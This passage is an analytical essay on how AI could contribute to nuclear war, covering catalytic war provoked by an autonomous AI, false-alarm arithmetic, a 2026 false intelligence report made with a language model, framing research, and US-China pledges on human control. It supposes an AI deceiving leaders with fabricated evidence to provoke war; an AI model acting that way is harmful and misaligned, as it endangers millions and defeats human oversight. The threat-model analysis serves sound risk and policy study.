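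Catalytic war, in which a third party provokes nuclear war between states, would let an AI avoid the two biggest obstacles, getting fissile material and defeating the controls on weapons. It would depend on communication and money, which an AI could obtain through a network. But it is a poor way to acquire a weapon, because the AI could not choose the targets or the time, or use the weapon as a threat. The AI would also risk destroying the power stations and data centres it ran on. The attempt could easily fail, since governments have been through decades of false alarms, spying and lies without a nuclear war.

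Its chances would depend on how tense things already were. Suppose that a warning system always detects a real attack, and also gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If *a* is the chance of a real attack on a given day and *f* is the chance of a false alarm, then

chance that an alarm is real ≈ *a* ÷ (*a* + *f*).

In peacetime, officers might put the daily chance of an attack at one in a million. An alarm would then be real only about 1 percent of the time, and they would have good reason to distrust it. If a crisis raised the daily chance to one in a thousand, the same alarm would be real about 91 percent of the time.

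These figures are invented, but they show why using two kinds of sensor helps so much. If a second sensor had the same error rate and its mistakes were independent, both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. Even in peacetime, an alarm from both would be real about 99 percent of the time. This calculation does not hold for deliberate deception, because someone who fakes one piece of evidence can try to fake another to match.

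An incident in spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, showed that AI can mislead a military by accident. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce the report, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

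Biddle's title overstates the evidence, since stopping a ship does not always lead to war. A person was using the AI, and nobody has suggested that the AI had an aim of its own. But the case supports one part of Panda's argument. A false claim from a language model got through an intelligence organisation and almost led to an armed confrontation with a nuclear power. A deliberate falsehood backed by fabricated evidence might get further.

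### Whether leaders would be misled

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that today's AI could contribute to a nuclear war while people remained formally in charge. In their view, it would only have to increase the amount and speed of information reaching leaders who already find nuclear war hard to think about. It would not have to launch anything, recommend a strike or intend any harm.

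Slovic and Lin support this with a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults. Researchers asked them to imagine a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and offered a nuclear strike on a city as a quicker way to end it. Support for the strike fell only slightly, from 31.6 percent among people told it would kill 100,000 civilians to 27.6 percent among those told it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin call this "psychic numbing", meaning that people's feelings don't keep up with the number of victims.

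When the researchers later showed people both strikes side by side, only 5.1 percent chose the one that would kill 2 million, but total support for a nuclear strike rose to 40 percent, mostly for the one that would kill 100,000. The larger strike had made the smaller one seem more acceptable. Everyone had accurate casualty figures, so leaders with accurate information might still be swayed by which options they are shown.

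The survey did not involve AI, and its participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. A president with advisers and responsibility for the result might choose differently. Still, the results suggest that an AI would not always have to lie to influence such a decision. If leaders relied on it to prepare their options, which options it included could greatly affect their decision.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues, by contrast, that no government is likely to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It responds partly to a King's College London study in which language models chose to use nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. The article argues that such a result would matter only if a leader let an AI make the choice or followed its advice blindly, and that politicians are far too confident in their own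 judgement to do either. Authoritarian leaders have even less reason to share control. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions.

There are technical reasons too. Nobody has data from real nuclear wars to train an AI on, and it has proved hard to build AI systems that an enemy can't fool with misleading data. AI Frontiers also argues that militaries have little use for AI in this area. They want it for finding and hitting thousands of moving targets in a conventional war, whereas nuclear plans mostly concern large targets chosen in advance.

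This is a good argument against governments handing over the launch decision. It is less reassuring about an AI acting on its own, which could try to mislead leaders without being given that decision. AI Frontiers itself predicts that AI will make war more likely by feeding arms races, deceiving leaders and leaving them less time to decide. By its account, leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to confirm an attack and choose a response, and new weapons that manoeuvre in flight could cut this to less than ten.

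AI Frontiers and Slovic and Lin mainly disagree about what it means for a leader to follow an AI. AI Frontiers doubts that leaders would follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. Slovic and Lin worry that AI could change that judgement through the reports, images and warnings a leader has already seen. A confident leader might ignore an AI's advice and still act on false evidence it produced.

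More time would help with both problems. At the Federation of American Scientists' meeting, one panelist said that delay in responding to a crisis can help calm it by giving diplomats and others a chance to talk. That is an argument against using AI simply to speed up nuclear decisions, and for telling leaders when AI has contributed to an assessment, as Shanahan recommends for generative AI.

### What governments have said about human control

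In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House summary of their meeting. Shanahan writes that it remains to be seen whether current or future governments will follow through.

Two years later Xi reached a broader understanding with President Donald Trump, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced after the two leaders met in Shenzhen (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent told CNBC that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

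The 2026 understanding is also less firmly documented than the 2024 agreement, which is in an official summary. Reports of the 2026 understanding rely on Bessent's description, which is general and includes no rule about who has to approve what.

The table sets these two statements beside two others:

| Date | Who | What they committed to | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, without mentioning AI | United Nations working paper |
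| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | White House written summary |
| December 2024 | US Congress | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the need for human action to carry out a presidential order | Policy statement in a defence law |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Human involvement in major military decisions that use AI | Bessent's spoken account |

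According to Shanahan, governments removed a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons from an early draft of an American-led declaration on military AI. The published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

None of these promises would bind an AI acting on its own. They could still make its task harder, because a government that kept them would leave the launch decision to people. But the promises allow AI to help with warnings, intelligence and advice, which is where Slovic and Lin expect trouble. Williams argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative article that it is unclear what human control means if leaders depend on an AI's assessment or have too little time to question it.

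Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) proposes extending the Biden-Xi agreement to all nuclear-armed states. States unwilling to sign a joint statement could each declare that they would not use AI in launch decisions. This would be a modest step and hard to verify, because governments can't inspect one another's command systems.

The United States and China have also agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (September 2026). If an AI tried to provoke a crisis between them, officials could use such a channel to ask about a suspicious event before responding. They would still have to decide whether to believe the answer, which would be hardest if each government suspected the other of controlling the AI.
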